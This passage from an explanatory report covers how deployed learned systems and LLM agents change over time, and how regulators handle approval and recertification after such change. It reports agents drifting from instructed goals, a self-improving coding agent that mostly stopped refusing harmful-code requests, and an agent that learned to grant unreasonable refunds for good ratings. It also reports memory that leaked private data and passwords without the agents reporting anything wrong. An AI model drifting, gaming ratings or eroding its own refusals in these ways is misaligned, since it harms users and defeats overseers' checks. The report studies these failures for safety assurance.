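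Continuous learning would require a new "no worse" claim after every change. Suppose each day's learning has a 99% chance of leaving the robot at least as safe as the day before, independently of other days. The chance that every step was harmless is 74% after 30 days and 8% after a working year of 250 days. Later learning may repair earlier damage, so these figures do not give the chance that the robot is now less safe than the approved version. A series of reassuring daily checks therefore cannot replace a direct comparison between the current robot and the version with the safe record.

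## How learned systems change with use: the measurements

A comparison between a used system and a fresh copy works only if both face the same tasks. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email assistant with a memory 1,867 messages, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company. The assistant's violations, such as leaks of private information, mounted up over those months, but violations also mounted up for a copy without a memory, because Enron was approaching collapse and its emails were growing more sensitive. Someone who tested only the assistant with a memory could have blamed the memory for violations that came from the change in the emails.

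Large language models and agents suit such comparisons because researchers can copy them exactly and replay the same history to every copy. Agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, use tools and often keep a memory. Most of the figures below come from these systems rather than from robots.

### Frozen models in changing surroundings

The American property company Zillow bought houses with the help of a model that estimated their value. Brecker and colleagues report that nobody adjusted the model to changing market conditions, so it overestimated what the houses were worth, and the company noticed late. Zillow lost $304 million and closed the scheme in November 2021. This case and Instacart's sudden loss of accuracy in March 2020 are single episodes, so they don't show how fast deployed models usually deteriorate.

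Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) work for the US Navy, which wants to automate tracking on the decks of its aircraft carriers, but the laboratory test in their paper, *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, used small pictures of digits. They trained a network on 80 pictures rotated by up to 10 degrees and then showed it 1,000 others. It recognised all the digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120.

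The network had not changed, so resetting it would have achieved nothing. Its accuracy depended on how far the digits had turned, so operating hours would be a useful guide to accuracy only if the digits turned at a steady rate. Goodman and colleagues could detect the change without knowing the right answers by training a second network to reproduce familiar pictures. Its errors grew as the digits turned further. A hospital might use the same method to find out that its new floor is unfamiliar to its delivery robot before the robot fails to detect a person.

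### Conversations of more than one turn

A language model's context grows with each turn of a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models, all since superseded, on conversations in which users revealed what they wanted bit by bit. They split each of 600 instructions into pieces. One instruction asked how long Jay would need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for his snowball fight, then added at most one fact per turn.

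Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models averaged about 90% with complete instructions and 65% with split ones. With split instructions, their best attempts at each task were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that the models tended to answer too early, guessing the missing facts, and then relied on those answers even after they received the facts.

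Two of the models also received the same facts presented in several ways. The scores below are averages over four kinds of task.

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93% | 87% |
| All the pieces in one new message | 91% | 84% |
| One piece per turn | 59% | 50% |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 77% | 67% |
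| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65% | 62% |

Repeating everything at the end of the conversation recovered only about half of the loss, because the earlier wrong answers were still in the context. Starting a new conversation with all the facts in the first message clears the context and avoids nearly all of the loss.

When Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, performance fell as soon as there were two, and splitting them further made little difference. Limiting these conversations to five turns would therefore have prevented almost none of the loss. The result does not extend to sessions of hundreds of turns, which could deteriorate in other ways. It also depends on the task, since translating a document a few sentences at a time caused no loss, because the model could translate each sentence without revising the others.

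The users were simulated too, by another language model, and the tasks were all in English with answers that a program could score. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse, since their simulated ones always gave the model all the facts it needed by the end. Their explanation for the loss is disputed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of capability, and reports a method that reduces the loss considerably. If this is right, better interpretation of users' requests could remove much of the need for a restart.

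### Long runs towards a goal

Agents can depart from their instructions during a long task, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) introduced a simulation in which an agent manages an investment fund with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. News and messages from stakeholders push it towards the other goal. Several models drifted in the original experiments, apparently because they copied patterns in their own context.

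Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and defined drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) ÷ total budget.

If the agent has invested its whole budget, this is the share of that budget in the wrong stocks. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, but all the newer models stayed at or close to zero.

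Models that had resisted drift often failed to do so when they took over from a model that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps until it had drifted, then had another model continue from the same context for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the instructed goal when they ran the fund from the start, usually drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

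In another version of the experiment, the instructions told the agent to minimise emissions until it passed a certain threshold and then to maximise profit. GPT-4o-mini again ran the agent first, and a newer model replaced it 10 steps after the threshold. Two of the newer models reliably reached zero drift within 10 steps when the emissions phase had lasted 16 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did when it had lasted 32. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited.

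Clearing the context would probably have remedied the drift, because the same models showed almost none when they started the first task with an empty context. Menon and colleagues did not test this remedy. Replacing the instructions while keeping the context was less reliable. When the researchers changed an agent's goal from profit to emissions after 15 steps, the GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

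A short test of obedience did not predict well whether a model would drift after a takeover. When a user's message directly contradicted the original instructions, Qwen3-235B kept to those instructions more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the models that drifted most readily after a takeover. The investment experiments used only 10 runs per condition, and results often varied widely between runs. A smaller set of experiments in a simulated emergency room, with five runs each, showed that the effect of an inherited context depends strongly on the setting. There, models were instructed to put insured patients first and pressured to treat the sickest first, so drift measured disobedience rather than harm.

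### Memory that lasts between sessions

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built office assistants for an imaginary medical practice and a university registrar to separate the effect of stored memory from that of changes in the incoming work. Each assistant received up to about 4,000 routine messages, with no attacker involved. After every 200 messages, the researchers copied the memory and tested the copy with the same 40 requests, without letting the assistant store anything from the test. They attributed a violation to the memory only if the same model answered safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to something in the memory.

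The violation rate usually rose as the memory grew, but how much depended on the memory's design. It reached 30% to 50% with memories that searched the whole history for related material, but stayed flat, often between 10% and 20%, with a memory that favoured recent messages. Shuffling the messages did not remove the rise, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

Some errors came from summaries. One assistant handled emails offering severance pay of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another, then stored a summary giving a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which appeared in none of the emails.

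These rates come from requests that had already caused trouble for at least one memory design in a trial run, so they do not describe everyday use. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. A language model judged whether each answer was unsafe, and it agreed with human judges in about 91% of 855 cases.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar rise in agents that work on a programmer's computer and keep notes in ordinary text files. They gave each agent 20 tasks that it could complete without revealing a password, along with between 0 and 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless notes about other work. The share of tasks in which the agent exposed a password rose with the length of the notes in all seven combinations of model and software, and no agent reported that anything was wrong. With GPT-5.4, the share reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another,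 but the difference between two failures and six is too small to establish that one platform is safer.

Deleting the office assistants' memory would remove every violation in the count, because the count includes only violations that a copy without memory did not commit. But the assistants would also lose the benefits of memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead offer a monitor that examines what the assistant has retrieved before it writes an answer. The monitor caught 97% to 98% of the violations, but its scores imply that around half of its alarms were false.

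Memory can also become less accurate. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems with artificial histories, mostly of 50 sessions. At intervals they asked the systems about facts from earlier sessions and marked the answers by rule, not with a language model. The table gives results for four systems, with GPT-4o-mini first and the newer GPT-6 Luna second.

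| Memory | Facts no longer stored | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored (percentage points) | Revised facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete history, searched for each question | 0% / 0% | 37 / 37 | 57% / 54% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 76% / 9% | 17 / 3 | 50% / 6% |
| Running summary | 88% / 56% | 15 / 21 | 56% / 13% |
| Repeatedly consolidated notes | 88% / 97% | 16 / 17 | 19% / 4% |

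A complete history loses nothing, but searches of it increasingly return similar facts about other people or projects, and a better model cannot use a fact that the search missed. When the model writes the notes, a better model can prevent most of the loss. GPT-6 Luna, managing its own notes, still had 91% of the facts after 50 sessions. Consolidated notes kept up with changes but lost almost all the facts that had not changed.

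The errors were hard to detect from outside because, in the searched history, GPT-4o-mini seldom answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. Zhu and colleagues also replaced direct questions with tasks that depended on the same facts, such as writing an email to "my gym". Accuracy on these tasks was lower than on direct questions from the earliest sessions, so a test that uses only direct questions will overstate how well a memory works in use.

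Updating the model can change the curve abruptly. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintains the memory, then compared the result with a run that kept the old model. Replacing GPT-4o-mini left its self-managed notes with 21 percentage points more of their facts, because the new model was better at keeping them. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 left its consolidated notes with 64 points fewer. A generally stronger model can lose more facts than the one it replaces if it rewrites notes more drastically. Memories that kept the complete history were unaffected, because the model did not rewrite them.

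### Agents that learn from their own results

Besides facts, some agents store lessons from past tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined a coding agent designed to draw strategies from its past work so that it would solve more problems. After three rounds on a standard set of software problems, the share of requests for harmful code that the agent refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

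The agent's weights did not change, and it read its strategies as part of its context. Removing the strategies would therefore restore its original behaviour, along with its original level of skill. Shao and colleagues tried a milder remedy, telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules. The refusal rate rose to 66.9%, recovering about a quarter of the drop.

In a customer-service simulation, an agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds and stored what it had done and how they had rated it. Every 10 rounds, the researchers gave it 10 test requests. The tests showed stable behaviour until round 50 and gave no warning that the agent would be much less safe by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and started to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

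Other experiments measured how easily a misleading record can produce this effect. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories in which an action had earned good ratings but was wrong for the next case. In one, a medical agent had often been rated well for reassuring people, and it then advised someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, took the wrong action in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the stored history. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, the percentage measures how vulnerable the models are, not how often such histories arise.

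An agent can also change its tools or working procedures. When eight models wrote software tools for one task and reused them in a second, more sensitive one, they performed the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In another experiment, a program spent 20 rounds improving the procedure that a coding agent followed. The final version had the agent produce three solutions and choose among them, favouring more detailed solutions even when the request was malicious. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and adding a safety instruction raised it only to 13.1%.

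### New weights

A neural network that trains on new material can lose older abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Shao and colleagues observed it in a computer-operating agent that had trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks. After the training, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided.

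Two language models that invent programming problems and train on their own attempts to solve them were tested for safety every 10 steps over 200 training steps. The share of safe responses to harmful requests declined gradually in both models. The training problems contained nothing explicitly harmful, so screening the data for dangerous material would not have prevented the decline.

Shao and colleagues then gave one self-trained model extra safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Restoring the original weights would recover that level exactly, but would also discard any programming skill gained since.

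Training in service can also make a system more capable. Goodman and colleagues built a classifier that combines several networks, each with two sets of weights. One set classifies inputs while the other keeps learning. The newly trained weights replace those in use only if they meet performance standards and, where the operator requires it, a supervisor approves. The researchers started with networks trained on digits rotated by up to 20 degrees, then presented digits rotated further at each step.

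When the pictures changed quickly, retraining made no significant difference. When they changed more slowly, retraining with fast replacement of old data kept the classifier usable well outside its original range, while slower replacement or no retraining led to a warning once the digits reached 50 to 60 degrees. The boundary between quick and slow is unclear, because the quick series moved by 10 degrees per step and the slow one by 5 to 20. Each result also averages only three runs. Still, the experiment shows that freezing a system is not always the safer choice when its surroundings change. Whether the retrained networks could still read upright digits, which a test for forgetting would measure, remains unknown from this experiment.

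### Which curves could support an interval

Setting an interval requires a curve that rises or falls steadily with something the operator can track, such as training steps, stored messages or sessions. The decline over 200 steps of self-training comes closest, because it was measured regularly and has a clear direction, but it comes from only two small models. The growth of violations with the number of stored messages and the loss of facts over 50 sessions were also measured repeatedly, but their slopes vary so much with the design that a figure from one system cannot set a limit for another. With GPT-6 Luna, the share of facts lost after 50 sessions ranged from zero to 97%, depending only on the memory system. A manufacturer would have to measure the curve for its own combination of model and memory, and measure it again after replacing either.

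The drop at the second turn of a conversation is consistent, but a limit on conversation length cannot prevent it. Goal drift depended more on the content of the context than on the number of steps. The coding agent's fall from 99.4% to 54.4% was measured only at the start and end, so the data don't show how the decline progressed in between.

The refund case shows that a sudden change can happen but gives almost no information about how often. If such incidents occur at a constant rate, a first one near round 60 is compatible with an average wait of anywhere from 16 to about 2,400 rounds. An operator would need many independent runs to narrow that range.

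None of these experiments involved a deployed safety-critical system. Zillow and Instacart ran real services, but the harm was financial loss or inconvenience. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cautions that the findings on persistent memory do not establish how common such failures are in deployed systems. There is still little research on whether a validation stays valid over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, published up to March 2026, and found 105 mainly about behaviour but only 14 about this question.

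## Which changes end an authorisation

Measurements can show that a learned system has changed, but not whether it may keep operating. An authorisation covers a stated system, so on a literal reading any change to the system would end it. A delivery robot that learns on its rounds changes slightly every hour and would therefore lose its authorisation within an hour.

### Why the approval seems to lapse

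The argument has three premises:

1. An authorisation covers only the system that the assessor examined.
2. A system whose behaviour has changed is not the system that the assessor examined.
3. A robot that learns online changes its behaviour every hour.

Each authorisation therefore covers the robot for an hour at most. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting one of the premises or making it false.

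The claim that any change in behaviour produces a different system is too strict. As a car's tyres wear, it takes longer to stop on a wet road, but its approval survives because the rules allow for wear down to a minimum tread depth. DO-330, the aviation standard for approving the software tools that companies use in certification, offers a more useful test. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how it treats three cases:

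- If the tool, its version, its operating requirements and its environment all stay the same, the approval continues.
- If only the environment changes, the approval continues provided that the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and the operating requirements still apply.
- If the tool changes, the applicant must requalify it, after an impact analysis to find which parts of the earlier approval remain valid.

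A tool needs requalification when a change affects the relationship between its output and the certification objectives, however small the change looks. Zietsman's account is second-hand, and he uses it to promote his own framework for documents that govern AI systems.

By this test, a new font on the robot's screen would not end its authorisation, but a small change to the confidence at which it treats a shape as a person might. The applicant has to show that a change is harmless, and for a robot that learns online, the applicant would have to show this again every hour. To avoid this, engineers and regulators can freeze the system between assessments, approve the procedure that changes it, or approve limits on its behaviour that a separate monitor enforces.

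### Freezing the system between assessments

A frozen robot remains the system that the assessor examined, because the manufacturer has fixed its weights and everything else that determines its behaviour, including its stored memory. The hospital can confirm that nothing has changed by computing a checksum, a short code derived from the robot's files, and comparing it with the one the assessor recorded. Any new version needs a fresh assessment before release.

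Medical devices usually work this way. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, counts more than 1,500 machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised by June 2026, and notes that those on the market are generally locked. European aviation is at least as strict, since EASA said in 2024 that it would not yet accept applications for continuous learning. ED-324, a European aviation standard for AI, is still in development, and Zietsman gives its target date as December 2026.

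A frozen system can still decline because the hospital around the robot keeps changing, as shoppers' habits did around Instacart's model. This decline can go unnoticed. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual degradation, because such degradation is not a reportable event.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on the European Union's rules, reports that the expense and documentation of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to keep a model static once it is on sale. A model meant to be frozen only until its next assessment can then stay frozen for the life of the product.

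### Approving the procedure that changes it

An authorisation can cover a device together with a procedure for changing it, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

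The plan has three parts:

- The Description of Modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The Modification Protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. According to slides from the FDA, it must consider each change separately and all of them together.

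*2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous version by the consultancy Innolitics, defines an authorised plan as a "technological characteristic" of the device. A device that changes according to its plan therefore remains the device that the FDA authorised.

Under a plan of this kind, the robot's manufacturer might be allowed to retrain the person detector every month on pictures from new hospitals, provided that each version finds at least 99% of the people in a fixed set of test scenes and at least 98% on every type of ward. Retraining for a new floor would fall within the plan, but teaching the robot to help patients out of bed would require a new authorisation.

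The 2024 guidance also covered changes that software makes automatically, which it called continuous learning, so in principle the FDA is more open than EASA to learning in service. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

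Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The developers also compared the two versions in subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was not meaningfully worse in any of them.

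In the United States, a manufacturer can often obtain clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Under the statute in FindLaw's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate.

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a "substantial modification" to such a system will require a new conformity assessment, regardless of any expiry date on its certificate. The Act counts a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt, including changes to a system that continues to learn.

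*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider might describe exact retraining steps and pass marks, or write only that the system will adapt to local conditions. If the second description were enough, the exemption could cover almost anything the system learned. The paper also notes that the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent. The proposed reform of that regulation would introduce predetermined change control plans.

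A plan can cover only changes that its author foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes this as a serious restriction for innovative systems, whose developers often cannot say, when they apply, what they will want to change. A plan can also permit a series of changes that are each acceptable but together harmful.

### Gradual decline through approved updates

Suppose the robot's detector finds 99% of people, and the manufacturer may release any version that is at most half a percentage point worse than the last. If twelve monthly releases each use the full allowance, the detector finds 93% by the end of the year. It then misses seven people in a hundred instead of one, although every release passed its test.

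Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the most recent one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for the plans the FDA had proposed that year. Their software classified patients as ill or healthy. To be approved, an update had to show that neither its sensitivity nor its specificity was more than five percentage points below that of a reference version, and that at least one was higher.

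In one simulation the updates got steadily worse. Each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures switched roles with each update, so every two approved updates lowered both by 1.25 points. In another simulation the updates improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of worsening and ten of improving. The table gives averages over 50 runs, and the number of versions includes the original.

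| Reference version | Steady decline: versions approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: versions approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no updates allowed) | 1 | 78.8% | 1 | 69.7% |
| Last approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| Original version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

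When successive updates got steadily worse, testing each one against the last approved version let both sensitivity and specificity fall by about seven points. Testing against the original version prevented nearly all of this loss because the basis for comparison stayed the same.

The results reversed when the quality of the updates rose and fell. The better versions had reached a sensitivity of about 80%, so a much worse update could still pass a comparison with the original's 70%. Testing against the original gave an average sensitivity of 76.6% over the whole run, barely above the 76.2% from approving every update without a test. The same could happen to the robot. If its detector had improved from 99% to 99.9%, a release that found only 98.5% of people would still be within half a point of the original but would miss 15 times as many people as the version it replaced.

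Comparing each update with every approved version protects against both kinds of loss. But repeated testing gives bad updates more chances to pass by luck. If each of 20 unacceptable updates has a 5% chance of passing, one will pass on average. Feng and colleagues therefore combine these comparisons with an error budget, which keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds at or below 0.2. Each new test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test has left the window.

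This caution delays good updates. In a simulation where each proposed version was four points better than the approved one, the method gave an average sensitivity of 75.3%. Testing against the last approved version gave 77.1%, and approving everything gave 79.0%. The method also depends on the ranking of versions staying fairly constant. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking change over time, so that an inferior update could temporarily look better, the approved software ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% without any updates.

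Feng and colleagues concede that their methods cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts might do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and leave the approvals in between to the automatic procedure. This would in effect set a recertification interval for both the procedure and the device.

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) studied the case where patients and medical practice change over time. Feng scores each prediction with a loss between 0 and 1, and the software may decline to predict for a fixed penalty. Feng proves that the average loss over the whole period cannot exceed this penalty plus a chosen margin. With a penalty of 0.10 and a margin of 0.02, the average loss is at most 0.12. In tests, the method learned to abstain when performance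 often dropped and to approve useful updates quickly when conditions were stable.

The proof assumes that conditions change by a limited amount from one period to the next and that someone eventually learns the right answer for every monitored case. It also limits only an average, so one month could be very bad even if the average stays within the limit. The harm from abstaining may also vary. A robot that stops and calls for help does little harm in an empty corridor but could do a great deal in the path of a resuscitation team.

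### Approving limits that a monitor enforces

An assessor can also approve limits on the robot's behaviour that apply whatever it learns. The authorisation might require the robot to stay below half a metre per second near people, keep one metre away from them and enter only certain corridors. A separate monitor, which does not learn, enforces these limits by taking control if the robot is about to break one. The assessor examines the monitor and the limits. Because both stay fixed, the authorisation still covers the robot even if it learns every hour.

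Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a design of this kind, called a Simplex architecture. A capable learned controller runs the machine, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. The simulated quadrotor that reloaded its software every 0.37 seconds relied on a safety controller in a similar way.

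The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces an older directive in January 2027 and sets limits on machines with "self-evolving behaviour". These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine may not alter its own settings or rules, even while learning, if this could create a hazard. If the component that ensures safety is itself self-evolving, an outside body must assess it.

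A monitor can enforce only limits it can measure. It can check speed and distance, but it may not detect that the robot has learned to leave medicines with the wrong nurse or to follow a confused patient too persistently. Even measuring distance depends on perception, and Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions also affect the simplified picture of the world on which such checks rely. If the monitor used the robot's own person detector, both would miss the same people.

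Learning inside the limits can also raise the risk if it makes the robot need the monitor more often. Suppose the monitor fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the robot needs it ten times a year, the monitor will fail about once a century. If the robot learns to hurry and needs it 500 times a year, the monitor will fail about once every two years, although neither the monitor nor the limits have changed. The approval should therefore also limit how often the robot may need the monitor.

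Some engineers treat change as a separate question even when a system has a monitor. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for Dstl, a British defence laboratory, that include a monitor with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. They also wrote a separate argument for adaptation over time, which covers whether the agreed changes are adequate and whether engineers will implement and deploy them correctly.

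### Voiding only the affected evidence

All three approaches still need a rule for changes that fall outside the approved terms. Ending the whole authorisation would discard sound evidence. For example, retraining the person detector does not affect the relay in the emergency stop, so the hospital should not have to repeat last month's relay test. There are also statistical methods for reusing a record of accident-free hours after a change.

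Srivastava (2026) proposes in *R-BED* that each piece of evidence carry a record of the exact configuration the assessor tested, the test conditions, a review date and the components the result depends on. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence would depend on the size of the change and how strongly the evidence relies on that component.

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
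|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person must confirm that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorisation until a deadline but cannot justify extending it. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved", and whoever granted the authorisation must review it. Srivastava also requires the authorisation to expire no later than any of the evidence on which it depends.

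If the manufacturer makes a major change to the robot's detector, its staged tests of person detection become invalid. Trials in busy corridors, which tested the detector along with other relevant components, must be repeated by a deadline. The emergency stop test remains valid because its record lists only the button, the wiring and the relay. If that record listed no components, any change larger than a patch would require a retest, since nobody could show that the result was unaffected.

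Srivastava describes the thresholds as illustrative and says that nobody has validated the method empirically. Sorting changes by size is its most doubtful feature for learned components. The criterion in DO-330 is a change's effect, regardless of its apparent size, and a small adjustment to a network's weights can have a large effect. The method also saves less work within a single network than across separate components. Tests with wheelchairs and tests with crouching nurses both depend critically on the same weights, so major retraining to improve one result invalidates both.

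Small changes can also accumulate. A robot that learns every working day might record 250 patches in a year. Each patch would require a review of evidence that depends critically on the learned component, but not of evidence for which the component is only "relevant", even though the robot could behave very differently by the end of the year from the one in the tests. Srivastava leaves this accumulation out of the rules and advises each organisation to set its own limit on cumulative change. To apply such a limit, the hospital would have to compare the robot with the version from the last full assessment rather than with yesterday's.

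## Repeating the certification test

Recertification means testing the system again, whatever the rule for when a change ends an authorisation. Over several years the delivery robot may take much the same test ten or twenty times. A long list of passes is weaker evidence than it looks, because some unacceptable versions pass by luck and others pass because the system or the people around it were prepared for the test.

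### Chance passes

Suppose the hospital wants a person detector that misses fewer than 1% of people, and it sets a test with a 5% error rate. A detector that misses exactly 1%, and so is just unacceptable, passes one such test in 20 by luck. If the manufacturer submits ten versions of this quality over the years, or resubmits the same one ten times with new test scenes, the chance of at least one pass is

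1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A hospital that sees only the resulting certificate does not know about the failed attempts. Passing all ten tests would be much stronger evidence, because a detector would almost never do that by luck, but only if the testers use new scenes each time. A frozen detector gives the same answers to the same image files, so passing the same test ten times is no more evidence than passing it once.

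deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, compares three ways of setting the permitted error when a system keeps returning for certification. The paper is a preprint, and all its experiments use synthetic data.

Halving permits an error of 2.5% in the first test, 1.25% in the second, and so on. These figures never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever certifying an unacceptable version is at most 5%, however many tests there are. In exchange, the tests get longer. A detector at the 1% limit completes n trials without a miss with probability 0.99ⁿ, so a test that allows no misses needs

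n ≥ ln(permitted error) ÷ ln 0.99.

The test requires 299 trials when the permitted error is 5%. Each halving of the permitted error adds about 69 trials, so after ten halvings the test requires 988.

The permitted error can also shrink more slowly. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a repeated cycle of training, freezing and certifying, and gives the kth test 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total permitted error. These shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, and they also add up to one.

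| Test | Trials if the error is always 5% | Trials with halving | Trials with the slower schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 299 | 368 | 368 |
| 5th | 299 | 643 | 637 |
| 10th | 299 | 988 | 766 |
| 100th | 299 | 7,195 | 1,216 |

According to deVadoss, assessors in practice reset the error to 5% for every test. This keeps the tests short but guarantees nothing about the series as a whole.

Alpha-investing treats permitted error as a budget that successful tests replenish. A test at error level a costs a/(1 − a) if the version fails it, and a pass adds a fixed reward of up to 0.05. With a budget of 0.04 and a test at 2%, a fail leaves about 0.02, while a pass raises the budget to 0.09. The method guarantees that

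expected false certifications ÷ (expected certifications + 0.95) ≤ 5%.

Roughly, at most one certificate in 20 is wrong on average. The method does not limit the chance that at least one is wrong, which grows as certificates accumulate. If a manufacturer submits only unacceptable versions, all its certificates are false, so the inequality limits it to an average of 0.05 certificates in total, however many versions it submits. If the allowed error were reset to 5% for each test, 100 such versions would earn about five certificates.

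deVadoss simulated 24 certifications in a row, each with 400 trials and a failure limit of 5%. On average, 70% of the versions failed in 2% of trials and the rest were exactly at the limit.

| Permitted error | Chance of at least one false certification | Share of acceptable versions certified |
|---|---|---|
| Halved each time | 1% | 21% |
| Reset to 5% | 23% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% |

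Halving rejected most of the good versions because the tests stayed at 400 trials. Under halving, a 400-trial test eventually allows no failures, and a version with a 2% failure rate passes it only about three times in 10,000. Resetting did better than alpha-investing on both measures, but only because most of the versions were good. If one false certification could kill someone, the hospital needs halving or the slower schedule, with more trials in each test as the standard gets stricter. Alpha-investing suits an authority that certifies many systems and can tolerate a few mistakes.

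A manufacturer could avoid any of these budgets by registering each version as a new product. deVadoss would therefore set one budget for the whole firm and let the firm decide how to divide it.

Luck can also affect a single test if testers watch the results and stop at a favourable moment. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses this by treating a test as a series of bets. In a simple version for the person detector, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each trial that there will be no miss, at odds that would be fair if the detector missed exactly 1% of people. If it misses 1% or more, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can safely stop once it reaches 20. If the tester bets the whole stake each time, it reaches 20 after 299 trials without a miss, as before, but a single miss loses everything. With smaller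 bets, the stake takes longer to reach 20 but can survive a miss.

### Test items that the system has met before

These calculations assume that the test scenes have not influenced the system. But good scenes are expensive, so assessors tend to reuse them.

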